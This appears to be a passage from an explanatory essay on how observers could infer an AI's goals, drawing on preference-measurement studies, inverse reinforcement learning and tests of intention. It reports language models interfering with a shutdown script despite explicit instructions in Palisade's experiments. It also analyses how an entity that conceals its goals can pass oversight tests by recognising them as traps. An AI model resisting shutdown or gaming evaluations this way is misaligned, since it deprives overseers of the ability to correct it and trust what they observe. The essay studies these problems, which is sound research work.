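Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect trained goals to be much stranger than this. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is the best-known statement of the case. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* summarizes its central thesis as the claim that AIs trained by methods like today's will have preferences very different from ours and, once more powerful than humans, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. The book compares training to natural selection, which rewarded humans for having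 descendants but produced creatures that often prefer to have few or none. The book's online material briefly argues that an AI would aim at something other than what people trained it for because there are many ways to perform well in training.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that this argument is an extended metaphor with no theory that data could test. The objection is stronger when combined with the evidence about generalisation. If training missed its target whenever there were many ways to do well, most of what deep learning does successfully should fail too. Yet a commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay remarks that assistants trained to follow instructions in English also follow them in other languages. Natural selection also could not show humans examples of what it favoured, whereas language models learn from countless examples of people explaining what they care about.

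This response refutes the general claim that trained systems don't acquire the goals people train them for. It is less effective against the claim that a vastly more capable system would find options unlike anything in its training, and that goals which had always led to the same actions would then lead to different ones. Nobody has yet observed such a system, so neither side can settle the question with data about today's models.

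### Preferences measured in language models

Researchers can at least ask whether current models have consistent preferences at all. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, presented 23 language models with pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The model had to say which it preferred. The researchers repeated each question with the options in the opposite order and then fitted a utility to every outcome, treating it as a random quantity with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. To compare two outcomes $x$ and $y$, they divide the gap between the means by the combined spread:

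$$z=\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

The probability that the model prefers $x$ to $y$ is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of $z$. If towers have a mean of 1, dishes have a mean of 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, $z$ is 1 and the model should choose towers over dishes 84 per cent of the time. If no choice of means and variances fits the answers well, the preferences are not coherent in this sense.

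Utility functions fitted the preferences of larger models better. One test looked for circular preferences, the flaw that a money pump exploits. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples of outcomes, but the largest models produced one less than 1 per cent of the time. When these models answered open questions, they named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. More capable models also had more similar preferences. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this is because the models learned from overlapping text, which would make the similarity a direct effect of their origin.

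Some of the preferences were alarming. The fitted utilities implied that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. These exchange rates come from a curve, $U(N)=a\ln N+b$, for the utility of $N$ units of something. If $a=0.5$ for two goods and their values of $b$ differ by only 1.15, one unit of the better good is worth about ten of the other. Halving that difference lowers the rate to about three, so a small error in the utilities can change the exchange rate a lot.

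Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found in *Randomness, Not Representation* that the main result about valuing lives did not replicate when the model could also answer that it was indifferent. A forced choice makes a slight leaning look like a firm preference. They also found that, on opinion survey questions, changing only the order of the answers or asking for a number instead of words often shifted models' responses by more than the typical difference between countries.

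In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. The models' overall ranking of 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But on average 60.8 per cent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. With no task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death, whichever of seven world regions the death was in. When it was writing a school essay, it did so for six of the seven regions.

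For the median pair of outcomes, the ratio between their utilities varied by a factor of 2.47 across the five contexts. A ratio of utilities isn't quite the exchange rate from the earlier study, and it can vary greatly when one of the utilities is close to zero, but the changes in rank don't depend on it. Trhlik and colleagues do not know whether the model's preferences change with the task or only its guess about what the user expects. The results fit the idea that models learn many characters from text, since a request for a Reddit post may bring out a different character than a request for an essay does.

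Ajayi and colleagues ran a more demanding test of whether models' preferences are consistent. Anyone who prefers a plain tower to a dish should also prefer a better tower to the dish. They wrote 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of an outcome from worst to best, and had models choose between every version and each of 30 other outcomes. A model passed a ladder's comparison with another outcome only if it never chose a better version over that outcome less often than a worse one. On average the models passed 59.5 per cent of the time, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on, passed 80.1 per cent.

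Larger models were not always more coherent. Without reasoning, the three sizes of GPT-5.4 passed 25.3, 54.1 and 41.3 per cent of the time, from smallest to largest. Reasoning helped all three, and the smallest with reasoning did better than the largest without it. The test is strict, because a single small dip counts as failure, and most curves did rise overall. The models almost always picked the better version when comparing two directly, so their failures don't come from misunderstanding the ladders. They did worst on personal freedom and religion and best on saving lives and species, perhaps because people disagree more in writing about freedom and religion.

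Other measurements look steadier. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), rewording the prompt changed models' answers to a values questionnaire by about 9 per cent on average, but their decisions in concrete scenarios by only 2.5 per cent. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) tested eight models on dilemmas that each came in five versions, and a model made the same choice in all five between 57 and 69 per cent of the time. Random choices between two options would do so about 6 per cent of the time. The study's finding that at least three versions agreed in every case is not evidence of consistency, because any five choices between two options include at least three that match.

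It is still unclear how much models' preferences affect their behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Slama et al., 2026) reports that measured preferences matched the advice models gave about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well the models did a task. The models' broad leanings, which their training helps to explain, are very different from the fixed final goal of an imaginary paperclip maximiser.

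### When the entity's concepts change

Even if we knew everything about how the machine acquired its goal, we would know only the goal it started with. The machine may have been running for a million years, and it has probably learned a great deal in that time. If its goal is defined in terms of "solid" objects and it adopts a new physics, it has to decide what the goal now means before it can plan. De Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* and argues that agents need a definite procedure for resolving it.

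Suppose the makers gave the machine a simple model in which each site on the plain either has a tower, worth 1, or has none, worth 0. The machine later develops a physics of particles, in which the word "tower" doesn't appear. It could translate its goal by giving each arrangement of particles $s'$ the average of the old values, weighted by how likely the old model would have been to classify it each way:

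$$U_{\text{new}}(s')=\sum_s P(s \mid s')\,U_{\text{old}}(s)$$

Under one reasonable translation, a hollow shell that the old model would have classified as a tower 80 per cent of the time is worth 0.8. Another reasonable translation counts only structures that would withstand a meteorite as the old towers did, so the shell is worth nothing.

The two translations agree about every tower the machine had built before, but they lead to different plans. Suppose a solid tower takes ten loads of rock and a shell takes one. With 100 loads, the machine can build ten solid towers, worth 10 in total, or 100 shells, worth 80 on the averaging translation. It would cover the plain with shells on that translation and build ten solid towers on the other.

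The machine's reasons for protecting its goal from change would not determine which translation it adopted, because it could regard either one as the correct understanding of the same goal. An explorer who had read the original goal in the makers' notes would still need to drill into one of the towers to find out which translation the machine had used.

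## Inferring goals from behaviour

If the explorers never find the makers' notes, they can still watch the machine and try to infer its goal from its behaviour. Suppose a crawler leaves the machine every morning and reaches a fork, where the left road leads to site A and the right road leads to site B. The explorers have watched for a year, and the crawler has gone to A every time. A natural explanation is that the machine wants something at A, but others fit the record equally well.

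### From a policy to a reward function

Reinforcement learning is the search for a policy that earns as much reward as possible under a given reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, reverses the problem by starting with a policy and searching for reward functions that would explain it. An observer applies it to the crawler in five steps.

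1. Describe the environment: the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability that each action leads to each next state.
2. Record the policy, which is what the crawler does in each state.
3. Assume a planner, the process that turns the machine's reward function into its policy. The usual assumption is that the machine plans perfectly, or perfectly apart from random slips.
4. Take each candidate reward function and work out whether a machine with that reward function and that planner would behave as the crawler does.
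5. Keep all the candidates that pass, and use some further rule to choose among them.

For a perfect planner, a reward function $R$ passes if, for every state $s$ and every action $a$,

$$Q^{\pi}_R(s,\pi(s)) \;\ge\; Q^{\pi}_R(s,a)$$

- $\pi$ is the observed policy, and $\pi(s)$ is the action it picks in state $s$.
- $Q^{\pi}_R(s,a)$ is the total reward, discounted for delay, from taking action $a$ once and following the observed policy after that.

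A policy passes the test if the machine could never earn more by departing from it for one step. If ending the day at A is worth $a$ and ending it at B is worth $b$, the crawler's habit passes whenever $a \ge b$. The pairs $a = 10$, $b = 0$ and $a = 10$, $b = 9.9$ both pass. So does $a = 0$, $b = -5$, in which case the machine has no interest in A and only wants to avoid B.

Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward function under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin, with a penalty for large rewards. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) calls such rules heuristics. A heuristic may well pick a sensible reward function, but the crawler's behaviour doesn't support that function over the others that fit it.

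### Rewards that no observation can separate

A reward of zero in every state fits any behaviour, because a machine that values nothing has no reason to prefer one policy to another. Both sides of the inequality are then zero whatever the crawler does. Amin and Singh note that no number of further observations can rule out this explanation. They set it aside by restricting their method to agents that care about something. That is reasonable when studying a mouse, but the explorers are less sure that the machine wants anything.

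Changing the units of reward also makes no difference. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four sites lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, just as a temperature is the same in Celsius and Fahrenheit. This ambiguity is harmless because both sets of rewards put the sites in the same order of preference, with the same relative gaps between them.

Another kind of change is more misleading. Give every state $s$ any number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and add a term to the reward for each move from a state $s$ to a state $s'$:

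$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Over a journey through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n$, the potentials of the states in between cancel, and the added terms come to

$$\gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If every journey ends in a state with zero potential, the total added reward is $-\Phi(s_0)$. This is the same for all journeys from the same starting point, so the best policy stays the same.

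Suppose the crawler earns 10 for reaching A and nothing for any other move, it takes one step to reach the fork and a second to reach A, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. If the fork is then given a potential of 5 and everywhere else a potential of zero, the crawler earns $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$ for reaching the fork and $10 - 5 = 5$ for going on to A. The whole trip is worth $4.5 + 0.9 \times 5 = 9$, the same as before. The crawler can't gain by driving back and forth either, because returning from the fork to the depot now earns it $-5$. But anyone who read the new reward function would think the machine liked the fork nearly as much as A.

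Amin and Singh avoid this problem by assigning rewards only to states. The added term depends on both the state the crawler leaves and the one it enters, so their reward functions cannot include it unless the potential is the same everywhere.

### When the planner is unknown too

All of this assumes that the machine plans well. Humans often make systematic planning errors, so an observer who assumes they plan perfectly may mistake those errors for preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could learn about an agent's reward function without assuming anything about how the agent plans.

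"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) defines a planner $p$ as a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. A pair $(p, R)$ explains an agent's policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. The paper assumes the observer already knows the agent's whole policy, so further watching could add nothing. Even so, it proves that for any policy and any reward function, some planner returns that policy when given that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always returns the policy.

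At least three explanations therefore fit the crawler.

| Explanation | Reward at A | Reward at B | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine wants A and plans well | 1 | −1 | Picks the highest reward |
| The machine wants to avoid A and plans perversely | −1 | 1 | Picks the lowest reward |
| The machine wants nothing and follows a rule | 0 | 0 | Picks A, whatever the rewards |

The difference would matter to anyone who wanted to help the machine. If the explorers parked the crawler at A permanently and the machine wanted to avoid A, it would get −1 when it could have had 1, a loss of 2. If they tossed a coin to choose between A and B, the expected loss would be 1 whether the machine wanted A or wanted to avoid it. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show more generally that no policy chosen without knowing the reward function can guarantee a loss of less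 than half the worst possible one.

### Why the simplest explanation does not settle it

An obvious objection to perverse planning is that it is needlessly complicated, so Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by program length, as Legg and Hutter do for environments. They find three reasons why this measure doesn't pick out the explanation that most people would consider reasonable.

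The first is that reversing an explanation takes very little code. If $-p$ is the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite, so that $-p(R) = p(-R)$, then

$$-p(-R) = p(R)$$

A programmer can turn "wants A and plans well" into "wants to avoid A and plans perversely" by adding two minus signs. The two programs have almost the same length, so a preference for short programs hardly distinguishes between them.

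A second reason is that following a rule is always one of the simplest explanations. Anyone who has the planner and the reward function can get the policy by running one on the other, so no explanation can be much shorter than the policy itself. "Follow this policy and want nothing" is only slightly longer than the policy. In symbols, with $p_\pi$ for the planner that always returns the policy and $c$ for a small constant,

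$$K(p_\pi, 0) \;\le\; K(\pi) + c \;\le\; K(p,R) + 2c$$

The reasonable explanation is also probably longer than this minimum, at least for humans. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person's planning would have to include how strong this effect is and why it is stronger for chocolate than for wine. If such details added 100 bits, an observer who weighted explanations by length would initially consider the bare rule about $10^{30}$ times as probable. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that the reasonable explanation is longer, and they call this claim a conjecture.

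Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the reasonable explanation of the behaviour takes a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann limit their claims to languages in which simple operations, such as reversing a sign, take little code. This restriction seems fair, since choosing a language because it gives the right answer would require already knowing that answer.

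The conjecture about length may not apply to the machine, which could be a nearly perfect planner with few quirks to describe, but the reversal applies to any planner. A planner's evolutionary history would not help identify its goals either, because an animal that wanted to starve and always did the opposite of what it wanted would eat as well as any other.

People still judge each other's wants all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they cannot have learned these from behaviour alone. They compare this to David Hume's point that facts about what is don't settle what ought to be. They think a few such assumptions might be enough if there is plenty of data, so they don't consider the problem hopeless. But the assumptions people share about each other may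 be wrong for the machine.

### Radical interpretation

Philosophers discussed a similar problem long before inverse reinforcement learning. Donald Davidson (1973) and David Lewis (1974) each published an essay called *Radical Interpretation*. Davidson imagined someone trying to understand speakers of a completely unknown language. If a speaker says a certain sentence whenever it rains, the sentence may mean that it is raining, or it may mean that it is snowing and the speaker mistakes rain for snow. The interpreter can't work out what the sentence means without knowing what the speaker believes, or the reverse. The explorers have the same problem when they try to infer the machine's planner and reward function from its behaviour.

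Davidson's solution is the principle of charity, by which we interpret speakers so that most of their beliefs are true and largely consistent with one another. Lewis also included desires. He imagined that we knew every physical fact about a man called Karl and asked how those facts would determine what Karl believes, wants and means. Lewis held that the answer should make Karl's actions reasonable given his beliefs and desires, and that it should attribute to him roughly the beliefs and desires we would have if we had lived his life.

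Interpreting a machine of unknown origin charitably would mean assuming that it has true beliefs, reasons well and wants the sort of things humans want. The evidence for these assumptions differs a great deal.

The explorers can defend the assumption about beliefs without knowing the machine's goal. The crawler finds its way to A through dust and rockfalls, so something in the machine keeps track of where A is. Even a perverse planner that was trying to avoid A would need to know where A was to reach it so reliably.

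The assumption about desires is much weaker. Lewis could appeal to Karl's life among other humans, but the explorers share no history with the machine. If the orthogonality thesis is right, they also can't infer from its intelligence that its desires are like human ones.

The assumption about reasoning would rule out the perverse planner. Davidson thought interpreters had to make it, because an interpretation that makes a creature thoroughly irrational removes the grounds for saying it has beliefs and desires at all. On this view, if a supposed desire to avoid A has never kept the crawler away from A, it isn't a desire. An interpretationist such as Dennett could accept this, but a representationalist can object that the crawler might contain a state that marks A as bad, with the connections to its motors reversed. Interpreting the crawler charitably would then give the wrong answer about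 what it wants, and its behaviour would never reveal the mistake.

A machine that plans perversely would be a very strange thing to build, so the explorers can reasonably assume that the crawler does not. They have to base this assumption on their beliefs about how machines like it arise, because watching the crawler can't justify it.

### Choosing what the agent faces

An observer who assumes that an agent plans well can learn a great deal about its goals by changing its surroundings. Amin and Singh give the example of an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square $x$. The agent may care only about $x$, or it may also get a smaller reward at another square, $y$, which lies on the way. By moving the walls, the observer could find that the agent prefers $y$ when $x$ is at least 11 steps away and $y$ is at most four.

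They then describe what an observer could do with complete control over where each action leads. Suppose there are 1,000 sites, and in each experiment the explorers can see what the crawler would do at each one.

1. Put the sites in pairs. At each site, let one action keep the crawler there and let the other take it to the partner site. Its choice shows which of the two it values more. This eliminates half of the candidates for the best site in one experiment, so about 10 experiments are enough to find it.
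2. Find the worst site in the same way, with about 10 more experiments.
3. At every other site, offer a choice between staying and a gamble. The gamble leads to the worst site with probability $\alpha$ and to the best site otherwise. Keep adjusting $\alpha$ until the crawler switches from one choice to the other.

If the worst site is worth 0, the best is worth 1 and the crawler switches at $\alpha = 0.3$, its current site is worth 0.7. Halving the range of $\alpha$ seven times gives every site's value to within 0.01, so the whole procedure takes about 27 experiments. In general, the number of experiments grows only with $\log(d/\varepsilon)$, where $d$ is the number of states and $\varepsilon$ is the error the observer will accept.

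Amin and Singh also tested a more realistic observer who could only put up walls. Their simulated agent lived on a grid of 100 squares, with a reward of 10 on one square, 1 on each of five others and 0 on the rest. Even the best of many methods that used a single maze misjudged the reward on at least one square by more than 5. They found it effective to choose each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses several tasks to identify the reward, and notes that the ambiguity remains if a human actively cooperates with the observer in only one environment.

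The method assumes that the agent plans perfectly in every environment, understands each new one, and keeps the same reward function throughout. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) consider such assumptions unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

In one of their experiments, they told GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, to reach a goal square on a small grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key in every run. When they removed the door but left the useless key, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves took it towards the key. An observer who assumed perfect planning would have to conclude that the model values keys. But it could just as well value only the goal square and plan badly when something nearby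 looks useful. The results fit both explanations, so Armstrong and Mindermann's problem applies to real agents as well as imaginary ones.

### Fixing an outcome

Another kind of experiment tests why an agent does something. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would make some other action just as good for it. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, which also destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to get the money, because he would no longer want to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. But he would still want to start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

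In a simplified form of their definition, an agent with policy $\pi$ intends the outcomes $Y$ if there is an alternative policy $\hat\pi$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\left[U_{Y_\pi}\right]$$

The left side is the utility the agent expects from what it does. The right side is the utility it would expect from the alternative if the outcomes $Y$ still turned out as they do under $\pi$. Suppose the crawler goes to A to fetch ore worth 10, and the trip uses energy worth 2. Going is worth 8 and staying is worth 0. If the ore arrived at the depot anyway, staying would be worth 10, more than going is worth, so the crawler intends to get the ore. The crawler also raises dust. If the dust rose anyway, staying would still be worth 0, so the dust is a side effect.

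An agent can act for several reasons, none of which is sufficient on its own. For example, Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to get a tax deduction, but she would keep her money if she got only one of these benefits. The definition therefore looks for the smallest set of outcomes that makes the alternative as good as the chosen action. This excludes irrelevant outcomes, such as receiving the charity's newsletter, but makes a full test impractical, because 20 possible outcomes give more than a million sets to check.

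These definitions use the agent's beliefs and utilities, which the explorers don't know. Ward and colleagues therefore add a version for observers, who fix the outcome and see whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent responds optimally to every change and switches policy only when it gains by doing so.

They apply the test to the agent in Langosco and colleagues' coin experiment. It kept running to the right even when the coin was directly in front of it, so getting the coin was not by itself enough to explain its behaviour. They also tested GPT-4, a language model from 2023. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told the user to call for help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. This suggests that it had been trying to get the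 user medical help.

Another test shows how the method can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user named the explosive and said they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, this result implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that the new wording made it give more weight to avoiding harm. The experimenters meant to change one outcome but also changed what the model knew or cared about. The explorers could easily do the same, since a delivery of ore would reveal to the machine that somebody was there.

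If they can't intervene at all, the explorers can still calculate how well the crawler's actions served a suspected aim. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, do this for cases such as a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian. They compare the probability of the event under the agent's policy with the highest and lowest probabilities that any reasonable policy could give it:

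$$\rho = \frac{P_\pi - P_{\min}}{P_{\max} - P_{\min}}$$

If the crawler could have made its arrival at A anywhere from 10 to 90 per cent likely, and its policy made it 82 per cent likely, $\rho$ is 0.9. The gap of 80 percentage points measures how much influence the crawler had. If the gap were only two points, a high $\rho$ would mean very little, so Cano Córdoba and colleagues weight each moment by the gap. When the original scenario leaves the answer unclear, their method also generates similar ones, such as one in which the pedestrian is visible earlier. A high score is evidence that the agent was steering towards the event, but it cannot show whether the event was an end or a means.

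### What each intervention rules out

In the fork example, suppose there is ore at A and the explorers want to distinguish four explanations: the machine wants the crawler to be at A, it wants the ore, it wants to avoid A but plans in a way that defeats this goal, or it has no goal and the crawler always turns left.

| What the explorers do | Wants to be at A | Wants the ore | Wants to avoid A, plans perversely | Always turns left |
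|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the roads, so that the left one leads to B | Turns right | Turns right | Turns right | Turns left |
| Deliver the ore to the depot every morning | Goes to A | Stays at the depot | Goes to A | Goes to A |

If the crawler turns right after the roads have been swapped, it is not simply turning left every time. If it then stays at home once the ore arrives by itself, it was making the trips for the ore. A failure to respond is less informative, as in Kenton and colleagues' test. A third road to an empty site C would also help, since a machine that only wanted to avoid B might sometimes take it.

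No experiment at the fork can distinguish an agent that wants to be at A from one that wants to avoid A but plans to get the opposite of what it wants. The two agents follow the same policy in every environment because the reversed planning cancels out the reversed reward. Amin and Singh assume that the agent maximises its reward, and their 27 experiments would not work without that assumption.

The rule-follower is also harder to eliminate than the table suggests. Someone could replace "always turn left" with "turn left unless the roads have changed places, and stay at home if there is ore at the depot". Each new experiment makes the rule longer, and eventually the shortest way to write it may be "do whatever a machine that wanted ore would do". A machine running that rule would contain a planner and a goal, like the rewritten agents that Orseau and colleagues discuss, so little would distinguish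 it from a machine that wants ore.

### How far behaviour predicts new behaviour

The explorers might give up on finding the goal and only try to predict what the machine will do in new circumstances. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how well an observer could do this under favourable conditions. They assume that an AI chooses the action with the highest expected utility according to its internal model of causes and effects. The observer knows what the AI did, in what circumstances, and how much utility resulted. They also assume that the AI is "grounded", meaning that it has correct beliefs about the effects of its decisions in the familiar environment.

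One example is an AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, for patients whose blood pressure is either good or bad. Among the patients observed so far, 40 per cent have good blood pressure. Treatment 1 works for all the patients with good blood pressure, and treatment 0 works for half of them. Across all patients, treatment 1 works 60 per cent of the time and treatment 0 40 per cent, so the AI prescribes treatment 1. The problem is to predict which treatment the AI will choose once doctors start giving everyone a second drug that makes their blood pressure good.

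The AI may not stay with treatment 1, even though that treatment always worked for patients with good blood pressure. The AI may believe that those patients differed in other ways. Nobody has seen what happens when a drug improves the blood pressure of the remaining 60 per cent, so the AI could believe anything about them.

- If it believes that treatment 1 would fail for all of them and treatment 0 would always work, it expects success rates of 40 per cent for treatment 1 and $20 + 60 = 80$ per cent for treatment 0.
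- If it believes the opposite, it expects success rates of 100 per cent for treatment 1 and 20 per cent for treatment 0.

The advantage that it sees in treatment 1 could therefore be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. Because the range includes both positive and negative numbers, the observer can't rule out either treatment. In this example, the lower limit is

$$\Delta_{\min} = P_1(\text{good pressure, success}) + P_0(\text{good pressure, failure}) - 1 = 0.4 + 0.2 - 1 = -0.4$$

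where the subscripts on $P$ stand for the treatments. If 90 per cent of patients had good blood pressure to begin with, and the treatments worked equally well for them as before, the limit would be $0.9 + 0.45 - 1 = 0.35$. The observer could then be certain that the AI would choose treatment 1. The more often the new circumstances have already occurred naturally, the more the old behaviour reveals.

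Seeing the AI in several environments narrows the range further. If the observer knows only that something about the patients will change, no amount of past behaviour can rule out any choice the AI might then make. Even in the familiar environment, the AI's behaviour can never show some of its beliefs, such as whether it thinks its decisions would benefit a patient from a different group equally.

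These results matter to the explorers mainly as a best case, because Bellot and colleagues usually assume that the observer can measure the utility the AI is maximising. They also consider an AI that pursues something slightly different from the measured outcome. If a good measured outcome counts as good for the AI at least 90 per cent of the time, they can still put the lower limit for treatment 1 at −0.64. If the observer knows nothing about the relation between the two, the limit is −1, the lowest possible value, and the AI's past behaviour gives no information about its choice.

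The explorers don't know what the machine values, and their arrival has changed its circumstances in ways they can't list. They may still be right to expect the crawler at A tomorrow, since tomorrow will probably resemble today. They have much less reason to be confident about what the machine would do if they blocked the road.

### Language models that resisted shutdown

A dispute that began in 2025 shows how hard it is to infer a motive even when researchers can repeat an experiment as often as they like. Palisade Research, which studies AI risks, gave language models a series of questions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes the design. Partway through, the model received a message that its next request for a question would run a script to shut it down. The researchers counted the model as resisting if it still answered later questions.

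In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) report more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Some models interfered with the shutdown up to 97 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 96 to 98), even when explicitly instructed not to. The wording and position of the instructions also affected how often models interfered.

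Palisade's original post, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, lists increasingly firm versions of the instruction to allow shutdown. One asked the model to "please allow" it even if the task was unfinished. A firmer one told the model it must, and the firmest added that this took priority over "literally any other instruction". Clearer instructions reduced resistance, but OpenAI's reasoning models still often disobeyed.

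One explanation for the models' resistance to shutdown is that they wanted to keep running. Another is that they had two instructions, to answer the questions and to allow the shutdown, and prioritized the wrong one. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, investigated the second possibility by examining the written reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, in Palisade's environment. The team concluded that the model was making a misguided attempt to finish what it took to be its main task. When they stated in the prompt that complying with the shutdown came first, the resistance disappeared.

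This is good evidence against a strong desire to survive in that model and setting, because clearer instructions should not remove such a desire. A weaker desire is harder to exclude. A commenter on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* argues that the model may recognise that avoiding shutdown helps with many goals, but not find this reason strong enough to override an explicit order. Another commenter, in a reply, distinguishes two kinds of instrumental reasoning: a model may resist because shutdown would stop its current task, or because training may have given it a general tendency to preserve itself. According to the reply, the first is enough to explain the results. Schlatter and colleagues also attribute the resistance to unfinished tasks.

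The two groups therefore disagree less than their headlines suggest. If a model avoids shutdown to finish a list of questions, survival is an instrumental goal, as Bostrom and Omohundro would expect, and it lasts only as long as the task. Ambiguity explains the results with vague prompts better than those with the firmest prompts. But a model may disobey even a clear order because it handles conflicting instructions badly, so disobedience does not necessarily show that survival is a goal.

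*Revisiting the shutdown problem* distinguishes the claim that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations from the claim that future systems will do so when the result would be an existential catastrophe. Palisade's experiments support the first claim, but according to the paper, they probably show little about cases in which both the shutdown request and the reasons for it are clear. The paper adds that most of the results for 12 of the 13 models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

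*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, makes a broader criticism of research on whether AI systems scheme, that is, secretly and strategically pursue goals of their own. It compares this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. In the best-known case, a chimpanzee called Nim learned to make many signs, but Herbert Terrace, who led the project, later concluded from video recordings that Nim was largely copying his teachers. The paper warns AI researchers against three faults in the ape research: attributing human traits too readily, relying too much on anecdotes and description, and lacking a strong theory to guide the experiments.

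Palisade's work includes over 100,000 trials, so it is hardly anecdotal. The criticism about theory is more relevant, because counting how often models resist shutdown doesn't show whether they are trying to survive, finish a task or follow the instruction they take to be more important. More trials can help only if these explanations predict different results.

A model might resist shutdown because it wants the remaining questions answered or because it wants to keep running. The test that Ward and colleagues propose suggests one way to distinguish these goals. Researchers could assure the model that another system will answer the questions after the shutdown. A model that only wanted the questions answered would then have no reason to interfere. A model that wanted to keep running would still have a reason, although it might comply anyway if it suspected a test.

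## Inspecting and questioning an entity that may conceal its goals

An entity conceals its goals when it chooses its behaviour so that observers draw a false conclusion about them. It selects the evidence with the observers' reasoning in mind, as when a model behaves well because it suspects a test. A crawler that always goes to site A poses a different problem. Its record fits several goals, but nothing suggests that it chose its route to make the explorers believe something.

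When evidence is only ambiguous, the explorers can look for an experiment, such as swapping the roads, where the remaining explanations predict different behaviour. But a machine that is concealing its goals can work out which result would reassure them and produce it. A well-designed experiment may even help the machine by making the reassuring result obvious.

To conceal its goal, the machine has to know that somebody is watching, have some idea of what they will infer, and have a reason to mislead them. The reason could be instrumental, such as avoiding shutdown. But a harmless machine might also mislead strangers to protect something its makers left in its care. Catching the machine in a deception would therefore not prove that its goal is dangerous.

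### What a passed test is worth

Suppose the explorers think the machine is equally likely to be benign or malign, where "malign" means that it would harm them if it could. They leave their supplies unguarded and watch from a distance. A benign machine would leave the supplies alone 99 per cent of the time, and a malign machine that doesn't hide its nature would do so 20 per cent of the time. If the machine passes,

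$$P(\text{benign}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{0.5\times 0.99}{0.5\times 0.99+0.5\times 0.20}\approx 0.83$$

Suppose instead that a malign machine would conceal its goal and pass 95 per cent of the time. Replacing 0.20 with 0.95 changes the answer to 0.51. The explorers have learned almost nothing, although the test and the result are the same as before.

Repeating the test doesn't help much. Ten passes in a row would make it almost certain that the machine was not openly malign, but if it could be concealing its goals, they raise the probability that it is benign only to 60 per cent. It would take 39 passes to reach 83 per cent. These figures also assume that the tests are independent. If the machine passes because it recognises unguarded supplies as a trap, it will recognise the next trap too, so later passes provide no further evidence.

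The explorers wouldn't know whether a malign machine would conceal its goal, so they could divide the malign half of their probability equally between machines that would and those that wouldn't.

| Machine | Before | Probability of passing | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.495 | 0.63 |
| Malign and open | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.050 | 0.06 |
| Malign and concealing | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.238 | 0.30 |

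If the machine passes the test, it is more likely to be benign, but also more likely to be malign and concealing its goals, because an openly malign machine would probably have failed.

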